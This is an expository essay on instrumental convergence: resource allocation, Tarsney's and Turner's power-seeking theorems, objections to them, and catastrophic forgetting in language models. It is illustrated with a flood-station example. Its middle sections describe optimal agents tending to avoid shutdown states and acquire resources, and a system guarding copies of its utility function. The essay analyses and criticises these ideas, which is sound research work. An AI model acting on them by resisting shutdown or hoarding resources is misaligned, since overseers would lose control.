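Omohundro's rule for dividing resources is the resource balance principle, which he also applies to storage for different memories. He illustrates it with the space in a body. If a slightly larger heart would add more expected utility than slightly larger lungs, the designer should take space from the lungs for the heart until the two gains are equal. The principle also covers code, groups, and the split between memory and processing.

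Suppose the station runs its forecasting programs on a separate machine and divides its 100 terabytes between new survey data and old records. Let x be the terabytes of survey data and y the terabytes of records. The survey data is worth 12√x points of expected utility and the records 6√y. The square roots represent diminishing returns, because the station keeps the most useful files of each kind first. (How it decides which records are the most useful is a question for the next section.) If v₁ and v₂ are the two values, the principle requires

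dv₁/dx = dv₂/dy, which here means 6/√x = 3/√y.

So √x must be twice √y, which makes x four times y. With 100 terabytes in total, the best split is 80 for survey data and 20 for records.

| Survey data (TB) | Old records (TB) | Total value | Value of one more TB of survey data | Value of one more TB of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 115.9 | 1.10 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 50 | 127.3 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
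| 80 | 20 | 134.2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 95 | 5 | 130.4 | 0.62 | 1.34 |

A station that started with 70 terabytes of records could gain about 18 points by reallocating the storage it already had. It should still keep some records, even though survey data is worth twice as much for the same amount of storage. With 95 terabytes of survey data and 5 of records, the station would have discarded records that were more useful than the survey data that replaced them.

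At the best split, one more terabyte would add about 0.67 points, whichever use the station put it to. This is the shadow price of storage, the extra expected utility from one more unit of a limited resource, and it is the most the agent should give up for another terabyte.

Drives cost $500 a terabyte. Suppose the station could otherwise spend the money on gauge repairs, which add 1 point for every $1,000. A terabyte is worth 0.67 points and the repairs it displaces are worth 0.5, so the agent should buy. With S terabytes, divided in the best way, the total value is √(180S) and the shadow price is √180/(2√S). The shadow price falls to 0.5 when S is 180, and any further terabyte would be worth less than the repairs it displaced. The agent should therefore buy 80 more terabytes for $40,000, which raises the value of its storage from 134 to 180 points and displaces repairs worth 40 points,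 for a net gain of about 6.

So the agent would buy only a limited amount of storage, but that amount depends heavily on the price. If drives cost $400 a terabyte and nothing else changed, the agent would buy about 181 terabytes instead of 80. An agent that values each additional terabyte only slightly may still buy many if they are cheap.

To choose between storage and compute, the agent compares what each adds per dollar. At 100 terabytes, storage adds about 1.34 points per $1,000. If a processor costs $2,000 and adds 3 points, it adds 1.5 points per $1,000, so the agent should buy the processor first. If a second processor would add only 2 points, the agent should buy storage next.

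The equation works when an agent can divide a resource finely and each further unit adds less than the one before. Suppose instead that a new survey would be worth 150 points if the station kept all 100 terabytes of it, and nothing if it kept less. Moving a little space from the records to the survey would then not seem worthwhile. The agent would have to compare the totals, 150 and 134, to see that it should give the whole disk to the survey.

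### Power as a range of possible futures

The storage example needs figures for one particular agent, whereas Tarsney asks what an outsider can predict without knowing an agent's goals. He models the agent's choices as a decision tree with finitely many branches. Each position in the tree gives the agent a choice of lotteries, which are sets of probabilities for the final outcomes. He defines power as the ability to influence those probabilities, so an agent has more power when it has a wider range of lotteries to choose from.

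He represents ignorance of the agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random. The draw must not favour any outcome over another or rule out any utility function in advance, and it must give zero probability to an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes.

Imagine that the station can either have a guaranteed six-hour forecast or switch everything off and have none. Someone offers it free computers that would also let it try for a full-day forecast, with an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of no forecast at all. The station would keep both of its existing options and gain a new one. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely to choose a position that expands its options in this way than one that doesn't. But some agents have no reason to choose it. An agent that rated no forecast at 0, the six-hour forecast at 90 and the full-day forecast at 100 would be indifferent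 to the computers, because it would never use the new option.

A stronger result holds if the new position improves on the old one in every direction. Suppose the station can aim at any of the three outcomes and get it with probability 80%, with a 10% chance of each of the others. Better equipment would raise the chance of the chosen outcome to 90% and lower the chance of each of the others to 5%. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all the outcomes would prefer the better equipment. An agent that gives the outcomes utilities of 100, 75 and 0 would raise its expected utility from 87.5 to 93.75. To get the equipment, it would accept a risk of up to about 6.7% of ending up with no forecast.

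Tarsney uses these results to support several items on the usual lists. Free information can only add to an agent's available lotteries. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery left, and it could probably have had much the same one by surviving and doing nothing. Money, energy and compute increase power in the stronger sense if they make the agent better at achieving any goal it might have. He considers this last connection the weakest, because it idealises what general resources can do.

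He also compares positions that lead to different outcomes. If swapping some outcomes would turn every lottery at one position into a lottery available at the other, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the position with the larger set of lotteries, though it may not be more likely to. Suppose one position offers a single lottery that favours outcome A over B, another offers two lotteries that both favour B, one more strongly than the other, and everything else is equal. The agent's choice depends only on whether it prefers A or B, so the extra lottery doesn't change the odds.

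No measure of power can rank every pair of positions and also predict what a random agent will do. In an example adapted from Tarsney's proof, an agent faces four possible outcomes. A better archive would let it rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. More computers would let it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that assigns a utility of 1 to three outcomes and 0 to the fourth would choose the archive, because ruling out the bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1, compared with 5/6 from the computers. An agent that assigns 1 to only one outcome and 0 to the rest would choose the computers, because making the good outcome more likely gives it 1/2, compared with 1/3 from the archive. An outsider who doesn't know which kind of agent it is can't say which resource it will acquire.

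The problem disappears for an agent that could achieve absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser could do better than that, and Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. But he thinks the general tendency towards power might reveal little about agents in a world like ours, where seeking power is risky and even the most powerful individuals are nowhere near absolute power.

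### Power as average achievable reward

The best-known theorems about power come from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which uses a different model, the Markov decision process. This model is standard in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The world has a finite number of states, each with a reward. At each step the agent takes an action, and the probability of moving to each possible next state is known. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% as much as one now. A policy specifies an action for every state, and an optimal policy achieves the highest discounted total reward.

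Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where R(s) is the reward in s, V* is the total reward from s onwards under an optimal policy, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The fraction in front converts a total into an average per step.

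Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. A dead end has a POWER of 1/2, which is the average reward of a single state. If the agent can move to either of two states and stay there, it will choose the better one, and its POWER is 2/3. With three such states it is 3/4, and with ten it is 10/11. Each additional option raises POWER, but by less than the one before, much as each terabyte added less than the last.

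Turner and colleagues then show that keeping options open is best under most reward functions. They count reward functions by taking one and reassigning its rewards among the states in every possible way. Suppose the station could permanently close, stay open with a larger archive, or stay open with more computers, and that the rewards for these are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Of the six possible assignments, closing is best only in the two that give it the reward of 10, so staying open is best in the other four. The proof pairs each assignment that makes the smaller set of options best with another that makes the larger set best, by swapping rewards between the two sets.

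This kind of counting gives a result at any discount rate if the options that follow one action include a copy of all the options that follow another. Few environments have this symmetry. The main theorem has less demanding conditions but applies only to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. For most reward functions, the optimal policies of such agents lead towards larger sets of states in which the agent could remain. A shutdown state is a single state that the agent can never leave, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions if the agent has several other places to stay. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules but varying the rewards. For most reward functions, the best policy avoids being eaten immediately, even though few of those functions resemble the game's usual score.

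The theorem concerns where such an agent ends up rather than the route it takes, so it doesn't show that the agent will gather compute and storage. Turner and colleagues give an example in which a state with higher POWER is a detour for most reward functions. They conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents when γ is close to 1. The theorems also assume that the world is finite, that the agent can observe it completely, and that the agent acts optimally.

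"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" also includes a result that limits the reason to hoard. If an agent can move between two states in one step, in either direction and with certainty, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. A patient agent that could always rent or return storage in one step would therefore have almost as much POWER without the storage as with it. Acquiring resources early adds much more POWER when they may not be available later.

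### Objections to the step from useful to acquired

Tarsney quotes the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's complaint that some definitions make it trivially true that power is useful. If power means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, an agent would of course benefit from it. Tarsney replies that his results are elementary but still informative, because they imply that an agent may take risks to gain a more powerful position, and they bring survival, information and resources under one idea. That seems a fair defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't establish whether a particular purchase gives an agent power in the defined sense.

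Most purchases give an agent some new options but close off others. When the station spends $40,000 on drives, it gains plans that need the extra space and loses plans that need the money, such as putting up more sirens. If the shop would always take the drives back for the full price, the station would lose almost nothing by buying them. If the shop would pay only $16,000, the station would have $24,000 less for other plans, even after returning the drives. Tarsney concedes that real choices rarely if ever expand an agent's options without closing off some others, and compares his results to theorems about free information, which also describe an ideal case.

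Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that something can be useful for an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Tarsney considers a similar case, an agent averse to seeking power. He answers that if we know nothing about the agent's preferences, an attraction to power is just as likely as an aversion, so the agent may still be more likely than not to seek it. This reply is much weaker when somebody has trained the agent and knows something about what it wants.

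The same paper finds that Turner and colleagues offer little argument for the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources. They might say that an agent keeps its options open by taking as many resources as possible. But according to Thorstad, Gallow's formal work finds only a bias towards preserving options, which is different from a bias towards making them as likely as possible to remain. Taking everything can also remove options, for example by leaving fewer other agents to deal with. An agent that avoids being switched off might therefore not seek more disks than it already has.

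They might also argue that seeking POWER already amounts to accumulating resources. Thorstad answers that POWER only means being in a good position to achieve one's goals. An agent could seek it to save whales or drink green tea, and how much matter or compute it would want depends on those goals. Showing that an agent would seek enough to endanger people would require a further argument about what it values.

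Thorstad also objects to the method of counting reward functions. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. In each state, the agent does something like counting sheep. Suppose Dreamland has ten states and the agent could stay in only two places outside it. If every state has a different reward, the highest is in Dreamland for ten-twelfths of the possible ways to assign the rewards. By the same reasoning, most agents should go to Dreamland and stay, so building one would solve the problem of agents that resist shutdown.

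The natural reply is that a sensible agent would see that the ten states are nearly the same and value them nearly equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this, but points out that it gives up the counting argument, because that argument was supposed to work without any knowledge of the agent's goals, and deciding which states count as different requires some. The same problem affects the station's two ways of staying open, which would count as one if the agent cared only whether the station was open.

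The number of reassigned reward functions also doesn't show how likely an agent is to have any of them. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we swapped the values he places on those two acts, we would get a possible person who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been that person. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reward functions are more likely than others and that designers try to specify good ones, but they add that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

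These objections don't refute Omohundro's basic point, because an agent that could use more storage and get it without giving anything up still has a reason to take it. But they do undermine attempts to use the number of options an agent would gain to predict how much it will acquire. That prediction requires knowing how much the next unit is worth to the agent and what the agent would give up for it, as in the storage example.

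### When an agent should save what it has acquired

An agent can have good reason to acquire a resource and save it for later. Suppose the station has fuel for 1,000 hours of computing, and next year's computers will do twice as much work with the same fuel. If none of the work is urgent, the agent should save the fuel until the new computers arrive.

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, apply this reasoning to the whole universe. To explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations, they suggest that advanced ones gathered resources early and are now mostly inactive, waiting for the universe to cool. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the word for sleeping through a hot summer.

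The reason to wait comes from Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy a computer must give off when it irreversibly changes a bit. The minimum is kT ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. Reversible computers, which can retrace their steps, avoid most of this energy loss, but not when they correct errors or clear memory for new data. At the present background temperature of about 3 kelvin, one joule is enough to erase about 3 × 10²² bits. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the background will approach a final temperature of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin in 1.4 trillion years, when one joule could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits.

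A civilisation would have to be very patient to benefit from waiting for the universe to cool. If it cares only about the amount of computation, a yearly chance of about 1 in 20 billion of losing its entire store would cancel the gain. Sandberg and colleagues argue that a mature civilisation would face little danger and could pause itself, so the wait would seem to take no time. It would also miss little by sleeping, because it would already have learned most of what it could from the present universe. Their argument also depends on the universe reaching a final temperature. If the universe went on cooling forever, waiting a little longer would always look better, and the civilisation would never use its store.

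Like Omohundro, Sandberg and colleagues assume that nearly all goals benefit from more resources. A civilisation that wants knowledge, for example, would spend them on processing and storage. But they note that if knowledge is valuable only when the whole civilisation shares it, the civilisation gains much less from expanding beyond its own supercluster of galaxies, because its distant parts will eventually lose contact with each other.

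Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, accept that resources are worth gathering but deny that there is any reason to wait yet. They argue that the hypothesis assumes a computer can release the disorder from erased bits only into the cosmic background. But the universe is full of things that aren't in equilibrium and can absorb disorder. For instance, an engine running between a hot body and a cold one can clear a computer's memory by moving the disorder into the cold body, until the two bodies reach the same temperature.

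In this way, a computer uses up negentropy, the amount by which a system's entropy is below the maximum for its energy. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error, whatever the temperature of the sky. The civilisation can erase as many bits of error with its negentropy now as it could later, so it loses nothing by starting early.

According to Bennett and colleagues, waiting becomes worthwhile only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up the differences within it. It then has a single store of warm matter and a slowly cooling background. The number of bits it can erase is proportional to r − 1 − ln r, where r is the temperature of the store divided by that of the background. If the civilisation waits until the background has cooled to a hundredth of the store's original temperature, it gets about 94 units of erasure. If it uses the store once when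 the background has cooled to a tenth, and again at a hundredth, it gets about 6.7 units each time, or 13.4 in total. A civilisation that used every tiny temperature difference as soon as it appeared would get almost nothing.

Even then, the civilisation could avoid waiting by walling off part of the background and using it as another store, for as long as it could find matter to build the walls. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of the universe gives a civilisation an extra incentive to take control of as much matter as possible, including matter that is otherwise useless. They warn that their model is crude and that a more realistic account of the expanding universe might remove the reason to wait. Under either theory, though, a civilisation with open-ended goals and little fear of loss should begin by acquiring resources; the theories differ on when it should spend them.

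## Which knowledge to keep when storage is limited

A station that buys only as much storage as is worth the price will eventually fill it and must then decide which records to erase. In his 2007 talk, Omohundro argues that a rational agent's memories serve only to improve its later decisions, so a memory of an experience that will never recur is no use to it. An agent that met a tiger and learned something that could save its life next time should keep that memory in full. It should compress less important memories, merge still less important ones into a general model, and forget the least useful.

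### A rule for keeping records

The agent can apply this as a rule by keeping any record whose expected future value per terabyte exceeds the shadow price of storage. A record's expected future value is how much it adds to expected utility over all the decisions it might inform, minus the utility given up to maintain it. The shadow price is how much a terabyte would add in its best other use, which was 0.67 points at the station's best division of its disks.

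Suppose the station sorts its 70 terabytes of old records into four groups:

| Records | Size (TB) | Expected future value | Value per TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge readings | 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Field notes | 4 | 7.4 | 1.9 |
| Photographs of the river near the town | 15 | 13.4 | 0.9 |
| Other photographs | 50 | 23.4 | 0.5 |

The agent should keep everything except the other photographs, which have the highest total value but add too little for the space they take up. That is only true on average, though. The 50 terabytes may include the only pictures of a bend before the river moved, and the agent should keep these if it can find them without too much sorting.

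A record can be worth keeping because the agent will probably use it, or because it would matter a great deal in an unlikely case. Notes on how an embankment once failed might have a 2% chance of mattering and be worth 300 points if they did. Their expected value is 6 points, the same as for a calibration file worth 6 points that the station is certain to use. If the station kept only its most frequently opened files, it would lose the notes.

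### Where the rule is hard to apply

The station doesn't know that the chance is 2%, but it could estimate future use from past use. If nobody has opened a file for ten years, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, gives a 1 in 12 chance that somebody will open it next year. But the formula treats all years alike, and old flood records matter most in a year unlike the recent ones. The station could also take some files offline for a year without erasing them and see who asks for them. That would identify files people need routinely, but would probably miss those needed only in a flood that comes every fifty years.

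Records can also be worth more together than apart. Suppose a set of water levels is worth 2 points alone, and a notebook for converting levels into rates of flow is worth nothing alone, but together they are worth 16. Each takes up 10 terabytes, which could otherwise hold data worth about 6.7 points. An agent that judged each on its own would erase both, although keeping both would gain more than 2 points. Duplicates cause the opposite mistake. Either of two identical files adds nothing while the other exists, so an agent that judged them separately and acted on both judgements at once would erase both and lose the information. To be sure of the best choice, the agent would have to compare whole collections, and thirty groups of records can be combined into more than a billion different collections.

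If the agent could collect a record again, keeping it is worth no more than the expected cost of doing so. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the station will need an existing 20-terabyte survey, which it could repeat for $30,000. That money would otherwise pay for repairs worth 30 points, so keeping the survey saves an expected 0.2 × 30 = 6 points. The agent should erase the survey, because it displaces other data worth 13.4 points. This is true even though the survey would be worth 100 points if needed, an expected value of 20 points, as long as the station would have time to repeat it and the riverbed would still be the same. Nobody can collect a gauge reading from 1961 again, so the agent should count its full value, including its quasi-option value.

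The station's goal may also change. If the town later asks it to forecast droughts, its summer low-water readings could become its most valuable records. An agent whose current utility function values only flood warnings has no reason to save them for that purpose. The town does, so it should either give the agent a broader goal or keep the readings itself. Even if its final goal stays the same, the station might find a new use for old data, for example if someone discovered that low-water readings show where silt is narrowing the channel.

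### Compression, summaries, backups and slow storage

The agent often has better options than keeping a record as it is or erasing it. It could compress the other photographs to half their size, which would take 3 points' worth of processing. It could pay someone to trace the riverbanks from them, which would cost 5 points and preserve 9 points of their value in one terabyte. Or it could move them to tape, which costs $50 a terabyte but takes two days to read. If half of their value comes from uses that can wait two days, they would be worth 11.7 points on tape.

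| Option | Value preserved | Survey data displaced | Other costs | Net gain over erasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep on disk | 23.4 | 41.6 | 0 | −18 |
| Compress | 23.4 | 18.3 | 3 | 2 |
| Trace the riverbanks | 9 | 0.7 | 5 | 3 |
| Move to tape | 11.7 | 0 | 2.5 | 9 |

Tape is the best of these options. The shadow price is accurate only for small changes, so the displaced survey data in the first row is worth more than 50 × 0.67 = 33.5 points. The station would give up its least useful survey data first and then increasingly useful data.

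Lossless compression lets the agent reconstruct every detail, but no lossless code can use fewer bits on average than the entropy of the data. To compress the data further, the agent has to decide which details to lose.

A good summary can be much smaller than the full record. Recording a million coin tosses takes a million bits, but the number of heads fits into 20 bits and is just as useful for estimating how often the coin lands heads. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, add that even such a summary slowly grows, because more tosses allow more possible averages. A summary also limits which questions the agent can answer later. If someone suspected that the coin had been swapped halfway through, the number of heads couldn't show whether it had. Similarly, the highest water level of each year is enough to estimate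 how often the river floods, but not how quickly it rises.

Backups use more storage to protect what the agent already has. Suppose a disk has a 2% chance of failing each year, and the station will need its gauge readings in thirty years. With one copy, the station has a 45% chance of losing them by then. If it keeps two copies on disks that fail independently, and checks yearly to replace a failed one, the chance falls to about 1%. The second copy therefore adds about 2.7 of the 6 points the readings are worth, well above the shadow price of the terabyte it takes up. But two copies in the same building could be lost in the same flood. Omohundro expects a self-improving system to copy its utility function and lock the copies in safe places, because it would consider damage to that function one of the worst things that could happen to it.

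Even when storage is cheap, an agent's usable memory is limited because the agent has to find a record before it can use it. Kumar and colleagues note that searching a larger memory takes more computation, so limited computing power restricts how much of a memory an agent can use. The station's tape archive, for example, could grow too large to search in time during a flood.

### Knowledge in shared parameters

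So far, the agent has been able to erase one file without changing another, but a neural network doesn't keep what it learns in separate files. It stores it in weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. Each answer depends on many weights, which it shares with other answers. Suppose the station trains a network on winter floods and then only on summer storms. The second round of training changes weights to reduce errors on summer storms, and many of those weights also helped to predict winter floods.

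The network may then forecast winter floods badly, although nobody decided to discard that ability. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989. The station could prevent it by making the weights hard to change, but the network would then learn less about summer storms. This trade-off between retaining useful knowledge (stability) and being able to acquire more (plasticity) is called the stability-plasticity dilemma.

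A network can also lose plasticity, learning less and less from new data, even when nobody is protecting its old knowledge. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) measures a related limit in a method that writes updates into a fixed amount of room inside a language model. In a sequence of four tasks of 500 facts each, each update left about 82.5% of the room available before it. At that rate, twelve updates would use up 90% of the model's capacity for further learning. After the fourth task, the model also kept only 31% of its recall of the first.

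Training doesn't apply the retention rule either. According to earlier work cited in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026), a model with too few parameters to store all the knowledge in its data first stores what appears most often. Frequency can be a poor guide to value, because the notes on the failed embankment may appear only once.

The station could avoid the interference by keeping new knowledge outside the shared weights. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) compares the options. External memory and added modules both keep information separate, but modules take up storage and the system needs a way to choose among them. Shared parameters let a system reuse what it learned on one task for another, but they risk interference. A station that trained a separate network for each season would protect its winter forecasts, but the summer network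 would have to learn from scratch how water flows downhill.

### Elastic weight consolidation

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (James Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2017) introduced elastic weight consolidation, an influential remedy for forgetting. The method is designed to change the weights that matter least to the old task.

After training on the old task, the method saves every weight. It then estimates each weight's importance from how strongly a small change in that weight would affect the probabilities that the network gives to its answers. The measure is the Fisher information, the average squared slope of the log probability as the weight changes. Finally, the network trains on the new task, with a penalty for moving important weights away from their saved values. It minimises

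L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where L_new is the error on the new task, θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its saved value, Fᵢ is its importance, and λ sets the strength of the protection.

For example, a network might have only two weights, a = 1 and b = 0 after the old task. Their importances are 9 and 1, so the error on the old task is ½[9(a − 1)² + b²]. The new task requires a + b = 3, and its error is ½(a + b − 3)². Ordinary training raises both weights equally, to a = 2 and b = 1, which solves the new task but raises the old error from 0 to 5. With a very small λ, elastic weight consolidation ends near a = 1.2 and b = 1.8, which also solves the new task but raises the old error only to 1.8. With λ = 1, the old error rises only to 0.5, but a + b reaches only 2.05, just over half of the way from 1 to 3.

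The method therefore makes the trade-off between old and new knowledge less severe but doesn't remove it. It also triples the space the network needs during training, because the agent must store a saved value and an importance for each weight. And because it gives each weight a separate importance, it ignores cases where changing two weights together would do little harm but changing either alone would do a lot.

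Another remedy is replay, in which the network trains on some old examples along with the new ones. The agent has to store those old examples, so it still has to decide which records to keep. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) compares a language model's accuracy on an old programming task before and after training on a new one. Accuracy fell from 100% to 5.43% with ordinary training, but only to 97.83% with replay. Replay didn't reduce learning of the new material, where accuracy was 93.80% with replay and 92.40% without it. On a separate set of questions with stricter answer requirements, however, accuracy on the old task fell from 100% to 73.96% even with replay.

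### How much language models forget

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (2026), O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues taught a language model with about 4 billion parameters twenty invented facts, one at a time, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled. In some runs, the training data repeated each fact in two fixed formats. In others, it used 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions and consequences. After the twentieth fact, the model trained on repetition correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts, while the model trained on varied examples correctly answered 46%. With a second set of facts, the scores were 3% and 37%.

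The experiment also showed that whether the model retained a fact depended mainly on how it learned later ones. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten more, using either kind of training at each stage. Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on the first fact by about 38 percentage points, while using them for the first fact made no clear difference.

Some of the forgotten facts had left traces. In 54 cases from the runs with repetition, the model failed every question about a fact but typically retained 69% of the rise in probability that training had given to a sentence stating it. Most of its wrong answers contained material from later facts. So the model may have lost access to a fact without losing the fact itself, which can't happen when new data overwrites a file. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't show how to recover such facts.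 They also didn't control for the size of the updates, and repetition changed the weights more than varied examples did. Even with the better method, average accuracy on a small set of unrelated tests fell from 81% to 62%.

They also tried a 2023 method that keeps successive updates to the weights in separate directions. It cut the overlap between updates by more than half, but accuracy on the harder questions about earlier facts was 46.7% with it and 44.4% without it, too small a difference to establish a benefit. By contrast, when the original model received a fact along with the question, 91% of its answers at least reflected the fact. This favours keeping facts that must stay exact in a file and looking them up.

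Forgetting was much milder when the training data resembled what companies would use. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali et al., 2026) further trained six models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters on web pages collected after their original training data ended, then tested them on questions about news from before and after that date. Five of the six models improved on both sets of questions, and average scores on thirteen general tests stayed within one percentage point of the original models' scores.

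Those averages hide how many answers changed in each direction. The model that improved most on true-or-false questions about older news went from wrong to right on 26.0% of them and from right to wrong on 9.3%, a net gain of 16.7 points. No model learned a lot while forgetting almost nothing. Across 191 comparisons, the share of questions a model forgot was roughly 0.6 times the share it gained, plus 2.5 percentage points. A model that newly answered 20% of the questions correctly would therefore forget about 14.5%, for a net gain of 5.5 points.

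Öncel and colleagues attribute the mild forgetting mainly to overlap between old and new data. Only 30–40% of the web addresses in their collections were new, and the web crawler had visited the rest before. Training on these pages again worked as replay, without anyone choosing what to replay. Training on the twenty invented facts included no such replay, and most of those facts contradicted what the model already knew. This probably explains much of the difference between the two studies' results, although the studies also tested different things.

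Some of the turnover may also come from guessing. If two systems guess at random on true-or-false questions, the first will be right and the second wrong a quarter of the time, which looks like 25% forgetting. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore subtracts the changes that guessing would produce. It compared almost 30 models with their earlier versions on 12 sets of questions and generally found low to moderate forgetting, with less in larger models. Teaching models to follow instructions caused the most forgetting on questions about culture and general knowledge, while performance in mathematics often improved.

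Harmon and colleagues also argue against relying on averages, since knowing about one American president doesn't make up for forgetting another. Similarly, a better forecast from the station for one bend of the river doesn't help people who live at another, so an agent that checks only its average score could lose something important without noticing. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) found in *CapTrack* that further training of models with up to 80 billion parameters caused losses beyond factual knowledge, also affecting robustness and default behaviour.

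How much training changes a model also seems to affect how much it forgets. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on examples of correct answers, even when both teach the new task equally well. The paper explains this by KL divergence, which measures how much the probabilities the model gives its answers on the new task have changed. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, and a larger change didn't always mean more forgetting.

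A designer can also reward retention directly. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) tested models that learned from 100 passages in sequence. A penalty for forgetting raised accuracy on the earlier passages from 14.64% to 20.46% and also improved accuracy immediately after learning. The models still lost most of the knowledge, so rewarding retention does not replace an archive.

### When forgetting is the best policy

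These studies treat a lost answer as a failure, but a learner with limited capacity may do better by forgetting. Kumar and colleagues propose judging it by its average reward over an unlimited future, subject to a limit on computation at each step:

maximise lim inf (T → ∞) E[(1/T) Σₜ Rₜ₊₁], with the sum running from t = 0 to T − 1,

where Rₜ₊₁ is the reward after step t. The lim inf is a cautious kind of limit. If the average never settles down, it takes the lowest level that the average keeps returning to.

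Under this objective, old knowledge has value only if it will help with future decisions. Forgetting how to do a task that will never come back loses nothing, although many tests of continual learning would penalise it. Forgetting something useful may also be acceptable if the agent can relearn it quickly. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a software engineer who has forgotten a programming language but can relearn it for a year-long project. An agent can also benefit from predicting which knowledge it will need. For example, people ask about ice cream mainly in summer and about an elected official mainly while that person is in office.

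Suppose the station's forecasting program has room for either a winter model or a summer model, and each season lasts 180 days. The right model scores 1 point a day and the wrong one 0.4. If the program relearns the right model at the start of each season, it scores 0.4 for 10 days and 1 for the other 170, an average of 0.97. If it keeps the winter model all year, it averages 0.7, and a compromise model that does equally well in both seasons might average 0.8. The best choice is to forget the old model each season and relearn the new one. If the river changed its behaviour every 12 days, relearning would average only 0.5, and the program should use the compromise model.

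So a small agent may keep learning forever in a world whose rules never change. A larger agent could store both models and stop learning. The small agent keeps forgetting because its capacity is limited, and no better training method would remove the need to forget.

Kumar and colleagues also use information theory to set a limit on what an agent can know. The information an agent retains about what it has to predict can't exceed the entropy of everything it retains from its past, so more capacity allows better predictions only if the agent fills it with relevant information. They divide the error caused by limited capacity into forgetting, which is useful information the agent had and discarded, and implasticity, which is useful information it observed but never stored. Neither counts as an error if later observations supply the same information in time.

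For example, suppose an agent can store one bit. It remembers whether an upstream gate is open, and then learns whether a downstream gate is open. Each gate was equally likely to be open or closed. Tomorrow the agent will have to answer a question about one of the gates, with a 30% chance that it is the upstream gate and a 70% chance that it is the downstream gate. If the agent keeps the old bit, it loses 0.7 bits of useful information on average through implasticity. If it replaces the old bit, it loses 0.3 bits on average through forgetting. The agent should replace the old bit, even though this would count as a failure on a test of its memory of the upstream gate.

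The objective has an important weakness for an archive, because no finite period affects an average taken over an unlimited future. Kumar and colleagues admit that an agent that performed badly for its first 10,000 steps could score as well as one that didn't. Similarly, a record that would save the town only once would add nothing to the average reward unless its effects lasted forever. Kumar and colleagues mention adding a second criterion that counts shorter periods, but suspect that many continual learners won't need one. The station would need it, because some of its most valuable records may matter only once.

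Rate-distortion theory, which goes back to Claude Shannon, asks a related question: how few bits are enough if the agent can accept some error? In general,

R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all ways of producing X̂ with E[d(X, X̂)] ≤ D,

where X is the original, X̂ is what the agent keeps, I is the information they share, d measures the error, and D is the average error that the agent will accept. Suppose water levels follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40 centimetres. If the typical error in the stored levels can be 10 centimetres, 2 bits per reading are enough in theory. Halving the error to 5 centimetres takes 3 bits, and each further halving takes one more.

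An agent can apply the same theory to what it should learn by measuring error in lost utility instead of centimetres. Suppose it is choosing among eight routes for a relief channel and thinks each is equally likely to be the best. The routes come in pairs, and the best route is only 1 point better than the other route in its pair. Finding the best route takes 3 bits of information. Finding only its pair takes 2 bits, and picking a route from that pair at random loses half a point on average. If the storage, survey time or computation needed for the third bit is worth more than half a point, the agent should stop at two. To make this calculation, the agent needs a measure of how much utility each error would lose, so it again has to predict how it will use what it learns.

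### The energy cost of erasure

Erasing information also uses energy, which could in principle be a reason to keep it. At room temperature, Landauer's minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Erasing a petabyte (1,000 terabytes, or 8 × 10¹⁵ bits) therefore takes at least about 0.00002 joules, roughly enough to lift a one-gram paper clip by 2 millimetres.

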